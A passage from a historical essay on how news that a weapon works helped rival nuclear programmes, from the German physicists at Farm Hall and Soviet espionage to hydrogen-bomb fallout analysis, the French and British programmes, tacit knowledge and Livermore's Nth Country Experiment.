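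Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this. They might have had their famous scientists keep publishing on harmless subjects, which is more or less what happened in Germany without anyone planning it. Popp and colleagues count about 500 German papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published during the war, including some by Heisenberg and Hahn. In Britain, Peierls read the German journals and was reassured, because so many of the people a large project would have needed were evidently busy with other things. Soviet physicists drew the same conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published.

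All these readers were right about Germany. However, a 1944 German paper made its writers look ignorant of the decisive point, and Oppenheimer, by then director of the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that they might be pretending. Anyone who knows that silence can be informative also has reason to distrust what a rival publishes. The Allies went on fearing a German bomb after they no longer had evidence of one.

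### Farm Hall

The German physicists thought that a bomb was possible in principle but could not be built soon enough to matter. According to the physicist Klaus Gottstein, Heisenberg told a friend in October 1941 that using atomic energy for large-scale destruction was "imagination run wild", though he did not rule it out for the distant future. In June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. In the model's terms, their p was fairly high, but their L was so low that they expected the war to end before they succeeded.

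From July 1945 the Allies held ten German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. The recordings show how a rival's experts reacted as the news of Hiroshima confirmed that a fission bomb was possible. The surviving record is incomplete. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, explains that the listeners transcribed only what they thought important and that, apart from a few passages, only English translations survive.

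On the evening of 6 August, Hahn told the others at dinner that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. In GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Heisenberg says he doesn't believe a word of it, and Hahn says he had expected it to take another twenty years. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints more of the conversation. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. It had not, so he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some dilettante in America was bluffing. He could imagine the Americans having ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235.

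The official bulletin at nine o'clock convinced them, and they immediately began to work out how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck suggested that they had used a vast number of mass spectrographs, instruments that use magnets to sort atoms by weight. Karl Wirtz favoured diffusion or photochemistry. The Americans had used both magnets and diffusion.

The Germans already knew about these methods, and Harteck had tried to separate uranium himself, but they had not seriously considered spending so much on it. Using a hundred thousand spectrographs seemed less absurd after Heisenberg pointed out that 180,000 people had worked on the American project. That figure was a hint, since it made it much more likely that the Americans had used a brute-force method.

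Heisenberg still misunderstood the bomb. Later that night he explained to Hahn how large it had to be. To split about 10^24 nuclei, which he took to be enough for the explosion, the neutrons must double in number eighty times. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions, in a random direction each time, so in eighty steps it gets about √80 × 6, or 54, centimetres from where it started. Heisenberg made this the radius of the bomb and put its weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that such a sphere would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

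Heisenberg had assumed that the uranium must be big enough to contain the whole chain reaction. But the reaction grows as long as each generation of neutrons produces more new ones than escape through the surface. This requires a radius of only very roughly one step, rather than the nine he had allowed.

Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms, which was much nearer the truth. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) also mentions an anonymous report to the army in 1942, probably based on Heisenberg's estimate, that gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms. Yet Heisenberg told Hahn, "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235.

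On 14 August Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture in which he had the theory essentially right. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, compared the two explanations and concluded that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb. Bethe, as quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, says that Heisenberg lacked critical information that he could have derived if he had tried. Bernstein and Cassidy also find no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the calculation during the war.

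The news corrected Heisenberg's belief that nobody could separate enough uranium-235. It also gave him a check on his answer, since an aeroplane had carried the bomb and so the bomb could not weigh 13 tons. It probably did not make the calculation much faster. Frisch and Peierls had needed only a few days in 1940, when nobody could tell them that a bomb would work, and Heisenberg took about a week. Confirmation gave him a reason to do the sum, much as it had given Galileo one to think about lenses. (He was also a prisoner with little else to do.)

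Building a bomb took much more than a correct theory. Wellerstein notes that highly enriched uranium accounted for well over half the cost of the American project. He adds that in 1947 Heisenberg still thought a plutonium bomb could be made by firing one piece of the metal into another, which is too slow to work.

The physicists' later accounts of their wartime beliefs are less reliable, because their stories began to change within hours. On the evening of 6 August, Heisenberg recalled that when an official had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, he had said no "with complete conviction". The next day he recalled telling an SS officer in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible. Weizsäcker was already arguing that the Germans had failed because they had not wanted to succeed.

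### Moscow before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet government had far better information than the Germans. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, passed it a summary of the MAUD report. By early 1942 several agents had reported that Britain, America and Germany were all working on a bomb. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British project in 1941 and went to Los Alamos in 1944. That year Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages.

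One piece of this intelligence seems to have been confirmation in the strict sense. In 1940 Soviet physicists calculated that a reactor could not run on natural uranium, but they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which is inefficient. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the British and Americans were working on reactors fuelled by natural uranium. That made them consider uneven arrangements, and Ord writes that they almost immediately discovered the best one, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator.

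This is the best example in this history of what Wiener had in mind. The Soviet physicists had an argument that it couldn't be done, and the news gave them reason to look for the flaw in that argument. The evidence would be stronger if we could be certain that the spies' papers contained no hint of the lattice.

At Potsdam, two weeks before Hiroshima, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon. Stalin seemed unimpressed, and Shapin writes that this was probably because he already knew. Hiroshima prompted him to act, and on 20 August 1945 the State Defence Committee put all atomic work under a new Special Committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design that closely followed the American one Fuchs had described.

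Hiroshima seems mostly to have raised the bomb's priority. The decree's timing suggests that proof of feasibility made the difference, but Japan had also agreed to surrender only days earlier, and peace freed money and people for other uses. The bomb had also become more valuable now that another power had destroyed two cities with it. Hiroshima probably strengthened the belief that a bomb would work, since spies' reports can be wrong or planted, whereas nobody could fake the destruction of a city. But Kurchatov's physicists had been working from those reports for more than two years, so any change in belief must have been greater among the officials who had to fund the project.

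### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the American government published an account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, expected his scientists to disperse after the war and start talking. He had the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth write the account to define what they could discuss, so that the government could prosecute anyone who revealed the key secrets it omitted.

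The project's rules allowed Smyth to include a fact if competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew and the news that the project had succeeded. He could also include anything that had no real bearing on making bombs, or that a small group in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover within a year. By allowing facts that scientists could guess from the project's success, the officials who wrote the rules acknowledged that confirmation helps rivals. They reasoned that once the world knew about Hiroshima, there was no point in hiding what a good physicist could infer from it.

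*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* covers isotope separation, reactors, plutonium and Szilard's failed attempt to stop publication in 1939. Smyth left out implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. The book had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it eagerly in Russian.

Ord thinks the Smyth Report served the Soviets mainly as a check on what their spies had told them, with one exception. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a fission product absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Smyth's editors had meant to keep this secret and removed the sentence from the second version. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

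### Was possibility the main secret?

Ord calls the bomb's feasibility one of the most important secrets, though it is only a single bit of information. Governments did not know the cost of a bomb even to the nearest factor of ten, or whether building one would take years or decades. Ord compares their position to an auction in which even losing bidders pay what they bid. The German physicist Erich Bagge described the personal risk at Farm Hall, saying that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". Proof that a bomb is possible removes much of that fear. As evidence, Ord notes that the Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942 and again straight after Hiroshima.

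The expansion of 1942 is weak support. What the Soviets had learned by then was that other countries were trying, and for most of that year nobody had even made a reactor work. The expansion was also small, as a comparison with the other programmes shows:

| Country | What it believed about a bomb | What it committed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | Achievable, on the strength of calculations | $1.8 billion, and 125,000 workers at the peak |
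| Germany, 1939–45 | Possible in principle, but not in time for this war | About 10 million marks |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | Probably achievable, according to its spies | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff |

The United States made its enormous commitment without proof that a bomb was achievable. The Soviet Union had good evidence that its allies thought one was, but it assigned only a few dozen people to the work because it was fighting a German invasion and had very little uranium. German physicists mainly doubted that they could finish a bomb in time. Confirmation might have mattered most in Germany, but news of an American success in 1945 would have come too late to make up for the years already lost.

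One reader of Wellerstein's essay argued that the only significant secret was the Allies' certainty that the bomb would work. Wellerstein replied that there are many levels of secrets. A government can decide that a bomb is feasible once it has a good idea of the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enriching the uranium before anyone else has shown that it can be done is a much bigger step. He thinks people fixate too much on bomb designs, which Groves did not consider the important part. As early as late 1945, some insiders argued that the government could declassify even implosion, since ignorance of it was not what kept anyone from getting a bomb.

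Wellerstein also leans towards thinking that the Soviets would have had a bomb at around the same time without espionage, because their main problem was a shortage of good uranium ore and most of the rest was a matter of spending enough. Ord repeats the common estimate that spying saved them one to two years. Both views are hard to test, but Kurchatov thought that the uranium the Soviets found in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, which suggests that ore mattered about as much as secrets.

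Later bombs are a better test of the saying, because every government learned from Hiroshima on the same day that a fission bomb was possible. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union had one four years later, Britain after seven years, France after fifteen and China after nineteen. Britain had sent its own scientists to Los Alamos and still finished three years behind the Soviet Union. If these countries had mainly lacked proof that a bomb was possible, they would have finished much closer together. They differed much more in when their governments decided to pay for a bomb, and in the uranium, factories and skilled people they had.

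## The hydrogen bomb: what tests, fallout and hints gave away

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and its builders can make it almost as powerful as they like. Developing it required a new idea as well as uranium and factories, so its history shows more clearly how outside news can help a search.

From 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worked on a design called the Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite one end of a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the reaction would spread to the other end. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam, Cornelius Everett and Enrico Fermi calculated that the reaction would probably fizzle out. Early in 1951 Ulam thought of using the fission bomb to compress a separate container of fusion fuel, and Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation to do this. All modern hydrogen bombs use this two-stage arrangement,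 called the Teller–Ulam design.

### What outsiders can learn from a test

The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The device, code-named Mike, weighed about 80 tons and exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In Berkeley, California, Teller watched a seismograph register the shock about a quarter of an hour later. He telegraphed Los Alamos that it was a boy, meaning that the test had worked.

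A foreign government with good instruments could also learn that there had been a very large explosion, and roughly how large. Washington said as little as it could. According to the National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952), the Secretary of Defense still thought on 12 November that any announcement was unwise. By then newspapers had printed sailors' letters home describing the explosion, and a few days later the Atomic Energy Commission admitted to "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". The Soviet leadership evidently believed the Americans had succeeded. In August 1953 the premier, Georgy Malenkov, declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb.

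A rival can learn much more from fallout. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris around the world, and aircraft can collect it on filters. History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name* explains that analysts can tell from the mixture of isotopes whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, whether light nuclei fused, and even whether fission and fusion began close together or apart.

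Four days after Malenkov's speech, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its designers called the Sloika, after a layered pastry. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes what a panel of American physicists under Hans Bethe worked out from the debris. The bomb contained enriched uranium and no plutonium, and fusion had contributed substantially to the explosion. The panel estimated the amount of uranium and the share of the energy that came from fusion, and concluded that the bomb was not a Teller–Ulam device. Bethe later described it as a single-stage weapon with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

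Teller had proposed a layered bomb of much the same kind, the Alarm Clock, in 1946, so the panel had a known design to compare with the evidence from the dust. A team that had never thought of such a bomb would have found the same isotopes harder to interpret.

A developer can't easily avoid these disclosures by not testing. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, reported that no experiment short of a full test would add much to their confidence that a given hydrogen bomb would work. But a successful test also shows everyone else that the bomb works. Underground testing, which became the rule after 1963, contains most of the debris but not the shock. Teller complained that it cut off what the Americans had been learning about Soviet bombs.

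### The proposal to postpone Mike

Oppenheimer's committee had opposed developing the Super. Six of its members wrote that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion changed. President Truman overruled them in January 1950 and publicly announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Isidor Rabi, another member, never forgave Truman for alerting everyone to a bomb that nobody yet knew how to make.

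In 1952 the question came up again, this time as one of timing. The State Department had set up a panel of consultants on disarmament, and its *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer; Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had organised American science during the war; Allen Dulles of the CIA; and two others. The panel wanted to postpone Mike, and Bush took the case to the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson.

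Bush's main reason was that the test would end the chance of the only agreement he thought possible with the Soviet Union, a promise by both sides not to test hydrogen bombs. Such a promise would need no inspectors, because each side would detect a violation by the other at once. He also thought it improper to explode the device three days before a presidential election and leave the winner to deal with the consequences.

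The panel was also worried about what Soviet scientists would learn. Oppenheimer testified that "we thought that they would get a lot of information out of it" (Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 1990). Bush said he was sure of it, with good reason, because he had chaired the review of the debris from the first Soviet fission bomb in 1949. The Americans had learned from that debris what type of bomb it was and a good deal about how the Soviets had made it.

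As long as nobody tested, the Soviet Union would have had neither proof that a hydrogen bomb worked nor any debris to study. But the Americans would have had no proof either, and both sides could have kept designing up to the day before a test. It would also have been awkward to separate permitted tests from forbidden ones. Two weeks after Mike, the United States exploded a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons (half a megaton), which was more powerful than the Sloika. Seismographs alone could not have distinguished the permitted bomb from the forbidden one, so verifying the treaty would have depended on debris.

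The proposal failed. When Acheson's colleagues discussed it in October, the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, wanted the idea put out of mind and any papers on it destroyed. Those who favoured the bomb had argued since 1949 that the Soviets would eventually get one, and that American restraint would mean choosing second place. They saw no reason to give up a lead for a promise that Moscow had not offered. Even a short delay would have been difficult in practice, because thousands of men were waiting in the Pacific and the forecasters could not say when the wind would next be right. Truman would have welcomed a technical reason to wait until after the election, but he would not order a delay himself.

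Two years later, at the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's government career, his support for a postponement was among the accusations against him.

### York's two alternative worlds

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later tried to work out what the United States would have lost if it had followed the 1949 advice not to develop the Super while the Soviet Union went ahead. This is a larger change than the one Bush and Oppenheimer proposed in 1952, when the device was nearly ready, so York's dates don't apply to a delay of a few months.

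York describes two possible worlds. In the one he thinks most probable, the Soviet Union still tests the Sloika in August 1953, but its first true hydrogen bomb comes in 1957 or 1958 instead of November 1955. In the "worst plausible" world, it still comes in November 1955. In both, the Sloika shocks the Americans into a crash programme, which benefits from better computers and succeeds between September 1955 and April 1956. Even in the worse world, the two countries get the hydrogen bomb within a few months of each other, and the Americans have a large stock of fission bombs in the meantime. He concludes that following the advice would have been safe.

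The difference of two or three years between York's worlds is an estimate of how much Mike helped the Soviet Union. York thinks it helped in two ways. Mike showed Soviet scientists that there was a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb than theirs, and its fallout may have given them useful information about what that was. He bases the length of the delay on a general comparison of how the two countries' weapons had advanced, which is weak evidence. If he is wrong, his claim about confirmation fails, but his conclusion about American safety still holds because he allowed for that error in the worse world.

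### Did Soviet scientists read the fallout?

Hirsch and Mathews made the strongest case that they did. They relied mainly on Bethe, who had written a secret history of the American programme in 1952 and whom they interviewed in the late 1980s.

They began by ruling out espionage. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviets the design of the fission bomb, left Los Alamos in June 1946, when the Americans were still planning the Super. Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on what Fuchs knew "must have led to the same failure". He also thought the Teller–Ulam design resulted from a series of accidents, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet scientists had followed the same course. Yet the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb three years after Mike.

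Hirsch and Mathews thought the explanation was probably in the debris. Inside Mike, uranium nuclei absorbed so many neutrons in an instant that they turned into isotopes far heavier than any in nature. American scientists found two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the fallout. Neutrons that dense suggest that something had squeezed the fuel much harder than chemical explosives can, and Bethe called compression the "key to the whole business". He said he could not prove it, but he thought that Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, could very easily have drawn the conclusion, and that three years was about the right time to act on it.

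Other weapons scientists were less sure. Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe as head of theory at Los Alamos, doubted in Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* that anyone could have deduced Mike's construction from its debris. Teller thought Sakharov was clever enough to have invented the bomb unaided. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argues that signs of an intense burst of neutrons would not be enough for an analyst to work out the design. He proposes a further clue that the analyst would also need, and supports this with measurements from a 1976 Chinese test. By Hirsch and Mathews' own account, Teller had realised perhaps as early as 1946 that compression would help, but had thought only of using TNT.

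It is also doubtful that the Soviets had any useful debris, though they certainly wanted to do what Bethe described. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow after an American test, hoping to find traces of the bomb in it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

In 1991 a Russian physics journal published a translation of Hirsch and Mathews' article and invited the country's weapons scientists to respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov replied five years later in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Yulii Khariton had been the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory since 1946, so he knew what had happened better than almost anyone, but he also had reason to want the credit for his own people. Soviet veterans have maintained that in 1952 their country could not yet collect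 and analyse fallout well enough to learn anything from Mike.

The documents mostly support them. Wellerstein and Geist find the first record of the two-stage idea in a memo that Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich wrote in January 1954. The memo's sketch shows a heavy box with a fission bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika at the other. The Sloika's great weakness was that chemical explosives could not squeeze it hard enough, and the memo proposes using a fission bomb instead. The coincidence that Bethe found remarkable is less surprising if Soviet designers arrived at the same idea by a different route.

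Soviet designers also behaved as if they had no inside information. For more than a year after the Mike test, they expected to build Sloikas in the megaton range, and they kept improving them until 1955, even after they had thought of the two-stage design. They tested a two-stage bomb at half its full power on 22 November 1955, and it yielded 1.6 megatons. Even then, they were not certain that American bombs worked on the same principle. This would be hard to explain if they had learned the principle from American fallout.

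Spies may have contributed more than Bethe allowed. In *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (1997), the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov describes a device for igniting the Super that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann tried to patent in May 1946. It used radiation from a fission bomb to compress a small amount of fusion fuel, which is half of the Teller–Ulam idea. According to *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018), a former Soviet intelligence chief said in 1996 that he had collected the documents from Fuchs in London in March 1948. The other half of the idea is to use a first explosion to compress a separate second stage. A spy's report that reached Moscow as early as 1945 mentioned this but did not explain how to do it.

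So by 1948 both countries had all the important pieces, but neither put them together for years. The Americans took until 1951, although they had Fuchs's design in their own files. Wellerstein and Geist, who have read the Soviet documents, judge that the spies' information was of limited value and did not lead to the 1955 bomb.

Mike might still have helped the Soviets by giving them a reason to look again at ideas they had put aside. This is the more modest and more plausible of York's two claims, but the timing offers it little support. If Mike's yield had persuaded Soviet designers that a much better method existed, they would probably have looked for it straight away. They seem to have thought that the Sloika could reach the same yield, so 10 megatons would probably not have looked to them like evidence of anything new.

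Seven years earlier, the Soviet project had reacted to a much vaguer hint. On 19 October 1945 the London *Times* reported that the physicist Marcus Oliphant had said it was now possible to make a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used on Japan. Goncharov writes that such reports unnerved the heads of the Soviet project. They sent a physicist to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, who told him that a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". They were not reassured, and by 17 December Zel'dovich was presenting a study of fusion bombs to the project's technical council. The council approved only some measurements, because the fission bomb remained the priority.

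### Britain and the debris of 1955

Bethe was more confident about Britain. The Americans routinely gave the British some of the debris from Soviet tests to get a second opinion. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that in 1960 the British said debris from the November 1955 Soviet test had given them the idea of compression.

This is second-hand testimony, and Bethe gave it almost thirty years after the conversation. He also thought the British had needed about three years to turn the idea into a bomb, but they took less. Britain tested a two-stage device in the Pacific in May 1957, which yielded only about a third of a megaton, and reached 1.8 megatons that November. If the idea came from the Soviet debris, the British analysed the samples, designed a new kind of bomb and had it ready to drop within eighteen months. This would have been easier if they already had the idea and the debris only confirmed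 it.

The British had other possible sources. Their government had decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, so its physicists had been thinking about the problem for more than a year before the Soviet test. Fuchs had also returned to work in Britain in 1946, and he could legally tell his British colleagues whatever he could tell Moscow about radiation and compression.

Even so, Britain is a better example than the Soviet Union of what fallout can reveal to a rival, because it had skilled analysts, good samples and a search already under way.

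### A word from London

France tested its first fission bomb in February 1960 but then struggled to develop a hydrogen bomb. China tested its first fission bomb in October 1964 and had a hydrogen bomb by June 1967. *From classified to commonplace* quotes President de Gaulle asking an administrator whether France would be the only one of the five nuclear powers without a hydrogen bomb.

By then French physicists had several competing proposals. In April 1967 one of them, Michel Carayol, suggested compressing a separate fusion stage with the radiation from a fission bomb. He had found the Teller–Ulam design, but his colleagues did not recognise it as the answer. According to Pierre Billaud, a senior member of the programme who had a proposal of his own, William Cook, who had managed the British hydrogen bomb project in the 1950s, spoke to the French military attaché in London in September 1967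 and told him enough to show that Carayol's idea was the right one. The French concentrated on it and exploded a 2.6-megaton bomb over Fangataufa, in the Pacific, on 24 August 1968.

If this is true, it is the closest case in the history of these weapons to a hint that only confirmed an idea the recipient already had. France had known for fifteen years that hydrogen bombs worked, but that had not been enough for it to build one. It had the right method on paper but no reason to prefer it to the others. Cook's hint raised that method from one possibility among several to a near certainty, much as the leaked detail did in the earlier numerical example.

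It is harder to say how much time this saved. The French test came eleven months after the hint and about sixteen months after Carayol's proposal. The Americans had taken twenty months from Teller and Ulam's report to the Mike test, and the Soviets twenty-two from the memo of January 1954 to their test. So France moved quickly, but not surprisingly so for a country that started later and knew that the goal was achievable. The French tested in the Pacific in yearly campaigns, so a wrong choice might have delayed them by a season or two. But they might also have confirmed that Carayol was right through more calculation, without any help from London.

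The story rests on the recollections of French participants, who have argued over who deserves the credit. Alain Peyrefitte, the minister whom de Gaulle had told to get the bomb, gave much of it to another physicist, Robert Dautray. Billaud had an interest in correcting him, but he had little interest in inventing British help, which makes the French achievement look smaller. Britain also had a motive. It was applying to join the European Common Market and needed de Gaulle's consent. (He vetoed the application in November all the same.)

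### The four followers compared

The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all built hydrogen bombs after the United States had shown that it could be done:

| Country | First fission test | First megaton-range two-stage test | Years between | Outside help with the two-stage idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | None needed |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | Fragments from spies; fallout unlikely |
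| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | Soviet debris, according to Bethe |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | Unknown |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | A British hint, according to Billaud |

Every follower except France took less time than the United States, as one would expect if confirmation helps. But France took longer than the United States even though four other countries had already succeeded. China took a third of the time France did, with hardly more information. Bethe called the Chinese success a puzzle he could not solve. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible may well have made all four governments willing to keep paying for one, but something else must explain the differences in how long they took.

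More specific information seems to have helped only those who were ready to use it. The Soviets knew about Fuchs's radiation device for years without seeing how it could be useful. Cook's few words helped because Carayol had already written his proposal, and debris could help the British because they had physicists who knew what to compare it with. A rival at that stage can learn more from a brief confirmation than a less prepared one can from many stolen documents.

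The two-stage design became public in 1979. Howard Morland, an American journalist with little scientific training, had worked it out from encyclopedias, published articles and conversations with physicists. The US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing it, but gave up after a college newspaper published a different account. Wellerstein notes that no other country acquired a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel.

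## What a rival still lacks after learning that it can be done

Many of the countries that never built a hydrogen bomb did not want one, but any that did needed much more than the news that it worked. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to build one: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a place to build and test, and institutions able to run a large construction project.

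In the model, a shortage of factories or skilled people lowers L, the rate of success. Suppose shortages lengthen a rival's average search from four years to twenty-five. Its give-up threshold rises from 0.2 to 1.25. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the project isn't worth starting even if the rival is certain that it is feasible. If the average search takes ten years, the threshold is 0.5, and confirmation can still change the decision. The case against giving confirmation much weight is that many rivals are too poorly equipped for their beliefs about feasibility to affect what they do.

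### Skill that documents do not convey

The least visible thing a rival lacks is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* based on their 1995 paper, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons depend on this knowledge. They suggest that if everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might vanish, and later builders would in a sense have to reinvent the weapons.

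Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos. By April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits in five lectures. Oppenheimer had written the year before that three experienced men, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that making a bomb would be easy for anyone with enough plutonium. But by 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, and many of its hardest problems had been in engineering. In eighteen months it used more than 20,000 explosive castings in trial implosions and rejected many more.

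MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they still thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25 per cent of the measured size of the explosion. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but couldn't.

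Some of these people had a motive for stressing skill, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that designers needed tests to keep their judgment sound. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. A better objection, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept, is that most of the designers had worked only on highly refined weapons, and a large, crude bomb leaves more room for error.

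The record of other programmes is mixed. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled, the first so badly that it left its tower standing. However, Livermore had deliberately tried something new, and foreign programmes with less help all seem to have succeeded at their first test.

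Copying a proven design was also slow. The Soviet team had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years. When Yulii Khariton requested 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, he was asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a successfully tested bomb design, which Pakistan then took several years to master.

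From the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to buy what it needed to build a nuclear bomb. It acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs, and it searched the open literature thoroughly. By 1991 its designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but Iraq had not built a bomb. One assessment called its lack of skilled people its "nuclear Achilles heel". Iraq was also held back by Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981, which left Iraq with the harder job of enriching uranium.

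MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that confirmation matters. Watching an older sister ride a bicycle doesn't teach a child to ride, they write, but it may keep the child from concluding after a few falls that riding is impossible. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952, and the French government committed itself two years later. On this account, confirmation influences whether a government funds a programme, but how long the work takes still depends partly on skill.

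Tacit knowledge also narrows the gap in value between learning that something can be done and learning how to do it. If a full set of drawings spares a rival only part of the work, a spy who steals them gains less than he thinks, and the assurance that the work will succeed makes up a larger share of what an outsider can provide.

### Britain's copy of the Nagasaki bomb

When Britain began building its own bomb in 1947, it knew that a bomb could be built, knew much of the method, and had people who had helped make the original. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and Britain had agreed to leave the written records behind, so former members of the British team compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs remembered the most because he had taken unusual care over the notes he made for the Soviet Union. Britain planned to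 copy the Nagasaki bomb and avoid repeating the work done at Los Alamos.

The British scientists had to repeat most of the work. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they had not taken part in every stage of making it. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The shaped blocks of explosive shrank unevenly in their moulds, and workers had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. The British also thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, and then worried that their copy might start a chain reaction while the crew assembled it in flight. In 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the design.

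In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. Britain tested its first bomb that October, after five years, longer than the Americans had taken to make the first atomic bomb.

Doubt about feasibility cannot explain any of that delay. A lack of skill explains some of it, but other government bodies were also reluctant to release trained staff, and Britain had less to spend on making plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the histories of these national programmes cannot show how long the design alone would take, because each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium at the same time.

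### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had tried to measure the design work separately in the 1960s. After France became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about an unspecified "Nth" country. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the laboratory's Nth Country Experiment, which tested whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb from unclassified sources alone.

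In May 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and agreed to work half-time. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces a statement in which Dobson says he had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had seen a model of a chain reaction made of mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one.

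They could read anything unclassified and ask for calculations or experiments. All requests went in writing to a committee of senior staff, who stood in for the Nth country's other laboratories, because a raised eyebrow might have given something away. The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler gun design, partly because it was a more interesting problem. (Two Livermore reviewers pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results.)

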